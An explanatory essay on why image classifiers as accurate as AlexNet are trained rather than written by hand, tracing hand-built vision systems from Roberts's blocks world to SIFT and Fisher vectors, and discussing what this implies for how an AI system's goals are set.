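# Why image classifiers as good as AlexNet are trained and not written by hand, and what follows for setting an AI system's goals

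## What is AlexNet, and what would it mean to design one by hand?

AlexNet is an image classifier, a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a category such as "tabby cat". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). That year it won the ImageNet contest, a public test of image recognition, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on about 60 million adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training algorithm, not a person, set the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network did well on about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

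Nobody is known to have written a program as accurate as AlexNet without fitting at least some of its numbers to examples. Many researchers reason that if people cannot write down how to recognise a cat, they will not be able to write down a capable machine that acts in the world either, so both the machine and its goals will have to come from training. How far that reasoning holds depends partly on what AlexNet is and what would count as making one by hand.

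### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving the strength of red, green and blue. AlexNet takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the picture shows a cat on a sofa, none of those numbers marks where the cat ends and the sofa begins. If the camera moves slightly, many of the numbers change but the correct label stays the same.

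Programs in the contest had to sort such pictures into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account, reports that the contest ran every year from 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The pictures came from the web, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled them. Contestants had roughly 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation, which means checking a program during development. The test used a further 150,000 images.

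Researchers usually measure a classifier by its top-1 and top-5 error. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the program's best guess is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is. The more lenient top-5 measure makes sense because a photograph often shows several things. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention images labeled "grille" and "cherry" whose intended subject is unclear. Five random guesses out of 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

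AlexNet gets from the 150,528 numbers to a label in eight layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The element that computes one such number is a unit, or neuron, and what it does is simple. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

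Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. Krizhevsky and colleagues call the max(0, ·) part a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without some nonlinear step like this, a stack of eight layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

The first five layers are convolutional. Each has a set of filters, small grids of weights that the program slides over its input. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. It moves four pixels at a time and produces one number at each of 3,025 positions. If its weights are positive on the left half and negative on the right, that number is large wherever the picture goes from light on the left to dark on the right, and the filter detects vertical edges. The strength of an edge at one spot is a feature, a quantity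 that a program computes from an image and uses to classify it. Filters in later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to combinations of those.

After the first, second and fifth layers, max-pooling shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the first two layers, a normalisation step also reduces a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same spot. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes in every number from the layer before. The eighth layer omits the ReLU and gives 1,000 scores, one per category, which softmax converts into probabilities. For category i with score zᵢ, the probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all 1,000 categories. The network's prediction is the category with the highest probability.

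| Layer | Filters, or inputs to each unit | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 290,400 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 186,624 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 64,896 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 64,896 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 43,264 | 442,368 |
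| 6, fully connected | 9,216 inputs | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 inputs | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 4,096 inputs | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The weight counts in the table are calculated from the filter sizes, exclude biases, and total about 61 million. The units total about 659,000, though the 2012 paper gives 650,000. The first-layer unit count comes from the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which corrects a figure in the original. Because the network applies each filter across the whole image, the first layer has over eight times as many units as weights. About 96% of the weights are in the three fully connected layers, but the small convolutional layers still matter a good deal. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 performance fell by about 2%.

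### Which score counts as "as good as AlexNet"

Several error rates are reported for AlexNet. The contest entry, at 15.3% top-5 error, averaged the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images in 22,000 categories, far more than the contest's own training set. The five networks without that extra training reached 16.4% together, the figure the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists for AlexNet. One network alone reached 18.2% on the validation images. Even with one network, the program classified ten versions of each picture (five crops and their mirror images) and averaged the results.

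Later researchers mostly use a ready-made copy from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch's documentation for *alexnet* lists a top-5 accuracy of 79.066%, or an error of about 21%, and a top-1 accuracy of 56.522%. This copy follows a slightly later design by the same group, has 61,100,840 parameters and uses only one central crop of each picture. Newer papers that claim to match AlexNet are often comparing against this copy. The contest entry's error was almost six percentage points lower, so a borderline system could match the copy but not the contest entry. For a single program written by hand, 18% to 21% is the fairer target.

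Trained classifiers have since improved far beyond all of these figures. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives winning top-5 errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The same book gives a trained human's error as around 5%.

### What people designed in AlexNet

A good deal of AlexNet is the work of human designers. People chose:

- The architecture, meaning the number of layers, the sizes of the filters, the pattern of connections and the ReLU. Some of this came from circumstance. The filters of the second, fourth and fifth layers draw on only half of the layer before because the team had to split the network across two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.
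- The loss, a number that says how wrong the outputs are and that training tries to reduce. For one picture AlexNet's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, p = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and p = 0.01 gives 4.6.
- The data augmentation, which multiplies the training pictures. The program cut random 224 by 224 patches out of pictures of 256 by 256 and mirrored them, which enlarged the training set 2,048-fold, though with highly interdependent examples. It also varied the colours, which took more than one percentage point off the top-1 error.
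- Dropout, which sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half at every training step. No unit can then depend on the presence of a particular other one. Without dropout the network overfitted substantially, which means that it fitted its training pictures at the expense of new ones.

Several of these choices build in knowledge about images. Using convolution assumes that the same kinds of pattern can appear anywhere in a picture and that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Mirroring the images assumes that a cat is still a cat when flipped left to right, and changing their colours assumes that an object stays the same under different lighting. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that even a dataset as large as ImageNet could not fully specify the task, so the model needed such knowledge.

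Not all the human choices came from understanding. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the four constants in the normalisation step by trying values on validation images. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving. People fitted these numbers to examples, as training does, but more slowly and only a few at a time.

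Nobody designed what the filters detect. After five to six days of training, the 96 filters in the first layer detected coloured blobs and edges at various angles. Colour made little difference to the filters on one graphics card, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This division appeared in every run, whatever random weights the network started with, though nobody had written it into the program.

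### Three readings of "by hand"

"By hand" can mean more than one thing, so some people who disagree about whether anyone can build an AlexNet by hand are just using the phrase differently.

In the strictest sense, designing a classifier by hand means writing its rules from an understanding of the task. A cat detector might trace outlines, look for two pointed shapes above a rounded one, test for whiskers and add up the evidence, and the programmer could give a reason for every threshold. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* that in ordinary programming, the programmer has to know in detail how to do a task to write an algorithm for it. She contrasts this with machine learning, which she treats as a search over programs. People supply a template with blanks in it, a set of examples and a way to score the results, and an algorithm looks for values to fill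 the blanks. In AlexNet, the template is the architecture and the blanks are the weights. A programmer who adjusts even one threshold until the detector does better on sample photographs is already fitting it to data.

In a looser sense, designing a classifier by hand can mean designing only its features by hand. People write the formulas for the features, and an algorithm then fits a classifier that turns the features into labels. AlexNet's main rivals in the 2012 contest worked this way. The runner-up averaged the predictions of several classifiers trained on such features, so it also learned from the training images. The gap between its 26.2% error rate and AlexNet's 15.3% therefore measures the benefit of learning the features too, rather than only the final classifier. It doesn't directly measure how well a program with no learning would have done.

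The third reading keeps the neural network but drops training, so a person sets every weight. Entering so many numbers is the lesser problem. At one weight per second, a single typist working without sleep would need just under two years to enter all 61 million, and a hundred typists could finish in about a month of working days. Good values certainly exist, since the trained network has them. Cotra also points to a theorem that a large enough neural network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, given the right weights. The greater problem is that the typists have no way of knowing what the right weights are. They could copy the weights of a trained AlexNet, but those values would still come entirely from the training examples.

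In explicit design, people choose every rule and number because they understand what it does. This includes written rules, and also a network with hand-set weights if the person setting them knows why each has its value. It excludes systems that fit a classifier on top of hand-designed features. The claim that no one has matched AlexNet without learning is about explicit design. For systems with hand-designed features, the question is how much of the task the human-written formulas can do before the fitted part takes over.

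### The argument from AlexNet to goals

The inference that many researchers draw has five steps.

1. A system that acts capably in the real world needs perception: it has to work out from camera images, or some similar flood of raw measurements, what is in front of it.
2. People cannot write such perception by explicit design.
3. Training can produce it.
4. So capable real-world systems will be learned.
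5. So their goals will enter through training as well, and nobody will write them into the program as a line of code whose meaning is plain.

Step 3 is an empirical claim, and the contest results after 2012 settle it for the sorting of photographs. Step 1 is also mostly empirical. It is hard to see how a delivery robot could do its job without telling a child from a bollard. But the step does not cover "all intelligent systems". A chess program receives the position in a form that a person has already structured, and a system that works entirely in text may never need to classify a photograph.

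Step 2 combines an observation with an inference. People have tried to program vision, and none of the results is known to reach AlexNet's level without fitting. The inference is that no such program can, and it needs a reason why the failure should last. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most computer vision researchers once believed a vision system needed careful hand design based on a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference even rejected a paper by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton conclude that "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. They had won the contest and were hardly neutral, and their claim is weaker than step 2. They hold that hand-engineering does not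 scale as well as learning, given enough data and computation. That allows for a hand-written classifier that is merely worse or arrives much later.

Cotra comes closer to step 2 as it stands. She writes that the functions trained networks end up representing would have been "difficult or impossible to write down ourselves". If explicit design is impossible, the later steps hold permanently. If it is only difficult, more effort or better tools might make it practical, and the later steps hold only while training remains easier.

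Step 4 goes beyond its premises, the first three steps, in two ways. First, the premises are about perception, but the conclusion is about whole systems. Engineers can put a trained classifier inside a program whose planning and decision rules they wrote themselves. Second, the premises cover only two ways of making a program, people writing it and an algorithm fitting it to examples. If some other machine could write readable code that people could not have produced, step 4 could be false even if the first three steps were true.

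Step 5 is the least secure inference, and the most depends on it. It moves from how a system gets its abilities to how it gets its aims, and these can differ. AlexNet is a partial counterexample. Its 60 million weights came from training, but the loss that directed the training was a short formula that people wrote and understood. The formula could be short because people had already looked at each training picture and labelled it, so it could refer to "the correct label" without defining a cat.

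For systems that act, the counterpart of the loss is usually a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Training tries to maximise that score. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, writes in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* that the programmers of such a system could put whatever reward function they liked in its source code. So on his account, people would still set part of the system's goals by writing code, even if everything else were learned. He adds that the wrong code would produce a system callously indifferent to human welfare, and that no one yet knows what the right code would be.

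## How far did hand-built vision systems get before 2012?

People have written programs to interpret photographs since the early 1960s. For about three decades, researchers in one large branch of the field wrote down what objects look like and how to find them. By the time the ImageNet contest began in 2010, the leading teams had stopped writing rules for what a cat looks like and instead wrote formulas for features, which a fitted classifier used to name objects.

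### Blocks, balls and cylinders

Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, described one of the first hand-built vision systems. It took a photograph of plain blocks and computed where each block stood in three dimensions. Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, described the system in detail. One program turned the photograph into a line drawing, and a second interpreted the drawing using three models: a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism. The second program could stretch, turn and move each model, and join several face to face.

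Much of the method is geometry. An unknown transformation R stretches a model and places it in the scene, and a known transformation P projects the scene onto the camera's picture. Their product, H = RP, takes each corner of the model straight to a point in the picture. From at least four pairs of matching corners and points, the program could calculate H, and then R = HP⁻¹. With more than four pairs, it chose the H with the smallest squared error and rejected the model if the remaining error was too large. This fits the position of a block to a single picture, so it is measurement and not learning. The fit left the block's distance from the camera unknown, so the program calculated it by assuming that the block stood on the ground.

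The harder part was deciding which lines belonged to which model. Trying every combination would have taken far too long, so Roberts had the program look for distinctive groups of lines. It searched first for a corner where three convex polygons met, each with three, four or six sides. If there was none, it looked for a line with such a polygon on each side, then for a polygon with an extra line at one corner, and finally for any point where three lines met. It then tried the cube, the wedge and the prism, in that order.

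Mackworth found several failures in Roberts's program by reading its published description, without running it. Given a wedge on top of a rectangular block, the program would find no model that fitted and give up. With another object, it would cut away the wrong piece first, because it always tried the cube before the wedge. Roberts chose that order because otherwise the program might split a cube into two wedges.

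Adolfo Guzmán's program SEE (1968) dropped the models and relied on the junctions between lines. For example, where three lines met in a Y, SEE treated the three surrounding regions as faces of one body. The rules kept failing on new drawings, so Guzmán kept adding more. Mackworth thought the constant patching was a sign of a basic flaw: SEE drew conclusions about the whole scene from local evidence in the picture. Later researchers worked out which combinations of edges are physically possible, which gave the study of flat-sided solids a proper theory. But the theory needed a complete line drawing, and Mackworth noted that simple line-following programs like Roberts's usually could not produce one from a photograph.

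In July 1966 MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group set out to write programs that could recognise more ordinary objects. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) divided the work into ten parts and assigned them to named people. The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders whose faces had uniform colour or texture, set against an even background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, then to tools and cups. The programs would find regions of constant colour or texture, trace their outlines and match them against written patterns. The suggested pattern for one face of a cylinder was a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite sides parallel.

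Papert's stated aim in this memo was to build "a significant part of a visual system", which is narrower than the plan to solve vision in one summer that later writers often describe. Still, the timetable suggests that he thought the project could get as far as cups and tools. *Summer Vision Programs*, a memo by one participant, documents some of the code the project produced. More than four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, were still asking for money for a vision project.

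### Rules for outdoor scenes

Houses and trees have no fixed shape that a program could stretch to fit an image, so in the 1970s and 1980s several groups tried to write down a large body of knowledge about each kind of object. SPAM, a system for interpreting aerial photographs of airports, had more than 500 rules.

ACRONYM, built at Stanford, kept closer to Roberts's approach. *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, 1979) explains that a user gave the system a geometric model of a particular object or a general type of object. The system then used rules to predict how the object would appear from a given viewpoint, and searched the picture for matching shapes. This method suits aircraft better than trees, because an engineer can state the geometry of an aircraft.

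VISIONS, a University of Massachusetts system for recognising objects in outdoor scenes, is better documented. Its builders first reported on it in 1978, refined it for eleven years and later wrote about why it stalled. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) describes how it worked by then. Each kind of object had its own schema, a small program containing the rules for recognising that object. The schemas ran in parallel and exchanged their findings.

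The schema for the shoulder of a road shows how detailed the rules were. It compared a region's colour and texture with the values expected for a shoulder and scored each from −10 to 10. A score above 1 counted as support, a score between −1 and 1 as neutral, and anything lower as evidence against. A region reached the highest confidence level only if it had the right colour and texture and lay next to a region that the road schema had already accepted. If either colour or texture counted against it, its confidence level could be no higher than "slim evidence". The schema for the painted lines on a road ignored the top third of the picture, on the assumption that it lay above the horizon.

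Draper and colleagues showed results for seven pictures, four of roads around Amherst and three of houses. *Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes* (Draper, Brolio and Collins, 1988) had mentioned experiments on nine. The system identified most of the objects for which it had schemas, and took one to two hours per picture after the initial processing. It left a barn unlabelled because nobody had written a schema for barns. In the same picture it missed the left-hand line on the road. Its model of a road treated every such line as optional, so it did not use the right-hand line as evidence for a left-hand one. The results are respectable, but seven pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate that could be compared with AlexNet's.

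*Knowledge-Directed Vision* (Draper, Hanson and Riseman, 1996) gives the builders' explanation. VISIONS had described houses as having windows, and windows as having shutters. When the group came across a picture of a house without shutters, they had to loosen the description, which made it fit more things that are not houses. Changes of viewpoint caused the same problem. A window looks rectangular from straight ahead but can look like almost any four-sided shape from other positions, so a rule that covers every view excludes very little. In some designs, adding rules for a new object could also disrupt recognition of old ones.

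Draper, Hanson and Riseman mainly blamed two other problems. The routines for finding edges, depth and shape were too immature, and nobody had a good general method for deciding which routine to run when. They believed that recent work on three-dimensional vision had largely solved the first problem, and they expected systems like VISIONS to become far more powerful. Fourteen years later, none of the leading entries in the ImageNet contest worked that way. That counts somewhat against their diagnosis, although researchers may also have dropped the approach because other methods were giving quicker results.

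The builders of VISIONS tried out each schema on a set of representative images, noted the failures and revised the schema, so even this system was not purely a product of explicit design.

### SIFT and HOG: describing a patch by formula

By the 2000s much of the field had turned to the more modest task of describing a small patch of any picture so that the description changes little when the lighting or viewpoint changes. The best-known result is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe (2004) presented in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* as a way to match different views of the same object or scene.

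SIFT first has to choose its patches. The encyclopedia article *Scale Invariant Feature Transform* explains that the program smooths the picture repeatedly and subtracts neighbouring versions from each other. It keeps the points where the difference is a maximum or minimum compared with nearby positions and nearby amounts of smoothing. These tend to be blobs and corners, and the amount of smoothing indicates how large a patch to take. Lecture slides from Colorado State University set out how a patch becomes 128 numbers:

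1. Resize the patch to 16 by 16 pixels and rotate it so that its dominant edge direction lies along the horizontal axis.
2. At each pixel, measure how fast the brightness changes from left to right (dx) and from bottom to top (dy). Together these form the gradient, whose strength is √(dx² + dy²). If dx = 3 and dy = 4, the strength is 5 and the direction is about 53 degrees.
3. Divide the patch into a 4 by 4 grid, so that each cell holds 4 by 4 pixels.
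4. In each cell, keep a tally for each of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Every pixel adds its gradient strength to the tally for its direction, and pixels far from the centre count for less.
5. Join the tallies into one list. Sixteen cells with eight directions each give 128 numbers.

Programs then usually rescale the 128 numbers so that the vector they form has a standard length. It is easy to explain why these steps help. If the whole patch brightens by the same amount, the differences between pixels don't change. If the contrast doubles, all 128 numbers double and the rescaling cancels the change. An edge that moves by a pixel usually stays in the same cell. SIFT was designed explicitly and it worked, but it describes only a patch, and nothing in the 128 numbers represents an object such as a cat.

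HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, uses similar tallies to find pedestrians. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005. It divides a whole window, typically 64 by 128 pixels for a standing person, into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, without picking out patches or rotating them. Each cell has tallies for nine directions spread over 180 degrees, so a light coat on a dark background gives much the same result as a dark coat on a light one. HOG then rescales the tallies in overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, which evens out local differences in lighting. The window holds 7 × 15 = 105 such blocks with 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers. Pedestrians are mostly upright, so it helps that HOG records where each edge is and which way it runs.

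### From patches to a whole picture

A classifier needs a list of the same length for every picture, but one photograph may contain thousands of SIFT patches and another only a few hundred.

The bag of visual words solves this by counting. An algorithm, usually k-means, sorts SIFT descriptions from many pictures into, say, 1,000 clusters. K-means repeatedly assigns each description to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its members. The final centres are the visual words. For a new picture, the program matches every patch to its nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs, which gives 1,000 numbers however many patches there are. The name comes from methods that classify a text by its word counts and ignore word order. The visual version ignores where the patches are, so a cat's ears could be anywhere in the picture without changing the counts.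 Many systems restored some of the layout by counting separately in each quarter of the picture, and again in each sixteenth.

A Fisher vector keeps more information. Here an algorithm first fits a Gaussian mixture to the patch descriptions. This is a set of K overlapping clusters, in which cluster k has a share wₖ of all patches, a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. For a picture with T patches, let xₜ be the description of patch t and γₜ(k) the probability that it belongs to cluster k. The first half of the Fisher vector contains, for every cluster,

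(1 / (T√wₖ)) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

This measures how far the picture's patches lie from the cluster's centre, and in which direction. The second half measures their scatter in the same way, with ((xₜ − μₖ)² / σₖ² − 1) / √2 replacing the last factor. A bag of visual words might record that 40 patches fell near a given word, whereas the Fisher vector also records which side of it they fell on and how widely they were spread. With K clusters and D numbers per description, the vector has 2KD numbers. Researchers often shortened SIFT's 128 numbers to 64 and used 256 clusters, which gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per picture.

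The last stage turns these numbers into a label, and all the leading systems trained this stage. A linear classifier, like AlexNet's last layer, gives each category a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, and its guesses are the categories with the highest scores. The most common kind is the linear support vector machine. For the tabby cat category, its training algorithm looks for weights that give pictures of tabby cats a score above 1 and all other pictures a score below −1, with as few and as small violations as possible.

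With 32,768 numbers per picture and 1,000 categories, such a classifier has about 33 million fitted weights, more than half as many as AlexNet. No one could have written those by hand either. The visual words and the Gaussian mixture, which come earlier in the process, are also fitted to example pictures, though without labels. People wrote only the formula for the patches and the method of summarising them.

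### The contest entries of 2010 to 2012

Russakovsky and colleagues give the methods and scores of the leading entries. The table leaves out AlexNet, which won in 2012.

| Entry | Top-5 error | Features | Fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, first: NEC Labs America with two universities | 28.2% | SIFT and local binary patterns, summarised in two ways | Support vector machine |
| 2010, second: Xerox Research Centre Europe | 33.6% | Fisher vectors | Linear support vector machine |
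| 2011, first: Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | High-dimensional image signatures from the team's Fisher vector work, compressed | One linear support vector machine per category |
| 2012, second: University of Tokyo | 26.2% | Fisher vectors and a related summary, graphical Gaussian vectors | Linear, trained with a passive-aggressive algorithm |
| 2012, third: University of Oxford | 27.0% | SIFT on a dense grid and colour statistics, summarised as Fisher vectors | Linear support vector machine |

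A local binary pattern, another hand-written feature, compares a pixel with its eight neighbours. It records a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each darker one, which gives one of 256 codes. A passive-aggressive algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights one training picture at a time. It leaves them alone if they already classify the picture correctly by a safe margin, and otherwise changes them just enough to reach that margin.

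These were good scores for their time. Eleven teams took part in 2010, and the median error was 58.3%, so the best designers were far ahead of the rest. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, and in 2012 the best entry with hand-designed features did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. A harder test explains these results about as well as a limit to the method does. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart, and Xerox's own error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012.

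Russakovsky and colleagues describe no entry from these years that lacked a fitted classifier, so the 2012 contest compared learned features with hand-designed ones rather than comparing learning with explicit programming. Using only the contest's training data, AlexNet's team were still 9.8 points ahead of the Tokyo team. In 2013, the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks.

### Effort, computing power or data

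Some vision systems learned their features from examples long before 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980), a network for recognising handwritten characters, alternated layers that detect local patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts. Its detectors were learned from unlabelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten postcode digits, using labels to set the weights in every layer. Their 1998 version, LeNet-5, had about 60,000 weights and misread fewer than 1% of the digits in a standard test. AlexNet has the same basic design but a thousand times as many weights, and it was trained on colour photographs instead of small grey images of digits.

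Both approaches had been around for decades, but hand-written systems may have been held back by a lack of effort, which is the easiest explanation to check. According to Draper and colleagues, the rules for road scenes in VISIONS took one and a half person-months and covered about twenty objects. At that rate, 1,000 categories would take 75 person-months, or a little over six years of one person's work, which any large company could afford. But the rate is unlikely to have held, because the twenty objects all came from one kind of scene with a roughly known viewpoint, and each description has to exclude every other object in the collection. A description of a window that works when the alternatives are roads and trees may fail once they include picture frames and television sets.

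Computing power explains part of the difference. VISIONS needed hours per picture, which limited how often its builders could test a change. A faster computer could also have searched through more possible interpretations. One ten thousand times as fast would have cut two hours to less than a second, but VISIONS would still have had no schema for barns, and a person would still have had to decide how loosely to describe a window.

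Data was scarce too, and the two approaches differ most in how much of it they can use. With a million labelled photographs, the builders of VISIONS would have found many more failures like the house without shutters. Someone would have had to think of a revision for each one and check it against everything else. A person can study perhaps a few thousand pictures, while a training algorithm can use the full million. The convolutional network of 1989 was short of data and computing power, and when both became available, its basic design won the contest. By then, people working on rule-based vision had access to the same computers and pictures, but nobody is known to have built a competitive rule-based system.

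This makes it unlikely that hand-built vision failed only because it came too early, but it does not show that a hand-built system could never succeed. Most researchers had stopped trying to build one well before ImageNet existed, so nobody has made a large, well-funded attempt to write a rule-based classifier with modern hardware and test sets.

### Where written vision code works

Hand-written vision code has done well where people control what the camera sees. Draper and colleagues observed in 1989 that special-purpose systems had considerable success in limited domains, while general ones did not. The rules can be strict if a scene can contain only a few kinds of object and the programmer knows all of them.

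Barcodes go further, because people designed the pattern for machines to read. In the twelve-digit code on American groceries, each digit takes up seven strips of equal width, which form two dark bars and two light spaces. A 3 in the left half is one light strip, four dark, one light and one dark. In the right half the colours are reversed. Digits on the left always have an odd number of dark strips and digits on the right an even number, so a scanner can detect whether it is reading the code upside down. The scanner compares the widths with one another, so the distance to the package hardly matters. It can also check the result, because three times the sum of the digits in odd positions, plus the sum of those in even positions, must be a multiple of 10. For 036000291452 that is 3 × 14 + 18 = 60. A programmer can write down all these rules because people set them before printing the first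 barcode.

Factory engineers can arrange the lighting and background to suit the camera. Suppose a metal plate should have four holes. When it passes between a lit panel and a camera above, the metal shows up nearly black and the holes nearly white. A program can treat every pixel darker than some middle value as metal, find the separate bright areas inside the outline, and reject the plate if there aren't four or if one is too small. The exact threshold barely matters, because almost no pixels have a brightness in between. The code depends on this lighting and would be useless for a plate lying in the grass.

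People can also write the rules for geometry, because the equations are known. A nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and its distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by that difference in position. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a gap of 10 centimetres and a difference of 20 pixels, the object is 4 metres away. The formula gives the object's distance but not whether it is a child or a bollard.

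Some robots need only perception of this kind. The first generations of Amazon's wheeled warehouse robots navigated by reading square codes on the floor, and they carried shelves in an area that people normally stayed out of. Such robots can work without recognising photographs, but only in buildings that someone has prepared for them.

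## Why can people not write down how they recognise things?

Almost anyone can spot a cat in a photograph, yet after the builders of VISIONS had refined their rules for eleven years, the system still covered little more than roads and houses. Philosophers and researchers have offered several explanations for this kind of failure. People may have no access to their own visual knowledge, everyday categories may lack definitions, rules may interfere with each other, or the program may be too long. It matters which explanation is right, because a large enough team could write a very long program, but extra staff would be little help if nobody knew what to write.

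### A rule for "cat"

Suppose a programmer starts with the rule that a cat has two pointed ears on top of a round head. A computer has only pixel values, so "pointed ear" needs its own rule. The programmer might reasonably start by defining it as a place where two straight edges meet in an upward point, at an angle of about 50 degrees. "Edge" then needs a definition too, such as a line along which the brightness changes by more than 30 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

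The rule for edges soon fails because of lighting. A black cat on a dark sofa may differ from it by only 10 levels, so the program finds no ear. If the programmer lowers the threshold to 5, the program finds edges all over the fur and the weave of the sofa. The shadow of a window frame may change the brightness of a wall by 100 levels, so the program finds a strong edge where there is no object.

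A rule that recognises a cat's ear by the angle at its tip has to allow for how the cat holds its head. If the ear is a flat triangle, 40 pixels wide and 40 high when seen from the front, the angle is 53 degrees. Turning the head by 60 degrees makes the ear look half as wide and reduces the angle to 28 degrees. Tipping the head forward by 60 degrees instead makes the ear look half as high and increases the angle to 90 degrees. To catch all these cases, the programmer has to allow any angle from 28 to 90 degrees, and the rule then also matches gables, tents, the corners of cushions and the ears of foxes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 positions to check, so even if the widened rule is wrong at only one position in a thousand, it finds about 50 false ears per picture.

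To look for ears only on top of heads, a program would also need a rule for recognising heads, and one of the best clues that something is a cat's head is that it has a cat's ears.

Another difficulty is occlusion, when one thing hides part of another. A cushion may cover one ear, and a sleeping cat may show neither, so the programmer makes the ears optional and adds rules for eyes, whiskers, paws and tail. If each of the five rules finds its part in 90% of cat pictures and the errors are independent, a program that requires all five parts recognises only 59% of the pictures. A program that accepts any single part again mistakes foxes and cushions for cats. The sensible compromise is to add up the evidence, but then the programmer must decide how much a tail counts compared with an ear, and can't find that number by looking harder at cats.

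Every term in the rule has turned into another recognition problem. The chain does end, since AlexNet gets from pixels to "tabby cat" in eight layers, but the programmer has no description of the steps in between. English has words for an edge and an ear, but hardly any for the patterns that would lead reliably from one to the other.

### What people know but cannot report

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that a person can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. He also considered the police method in which a witness builds a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witness can show what the face looks like this way, but only by recognising which features match, and cannot explain how they recognise them either.

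People cannot even access the measurements from which their own vision starts. In 1995 Edward Adelson, who studies vision at MIT, drew a chequerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A light square in the shadow and a dark square outside it have the same grey value, but they look different, even to a viewer who knows they match. The viewer sees the board with the shadow already discounted. Someone who tries to write a vision program by describing what they see is therefore describing the result of visual processing and leaving out the steps that produce it.

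The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing from the 1960s against the assumption that human skill consists of following rules. Each rule needs another rule about when to apply it, and he thought people stop this regress through practised skill and a grasp of the whole situation. Later, he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow explicit rules but experts no longer do, and that an engineer who presses an expert for rules therefore gets the ones a beginner uses.

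This fits the history of hand-built vision well, but as an argument about what machines can do, it needs a distinction that the mathematician Alan Turing drew in 1950. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might show red and green together through some fault. But he separated rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does. The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct is no evidence against a complete set of laws of behaviour. A trained classifier, for example, runs entirely on arithmetic that a computer can carry out, although nobody could have stated that arithmetic as rules of conduct.

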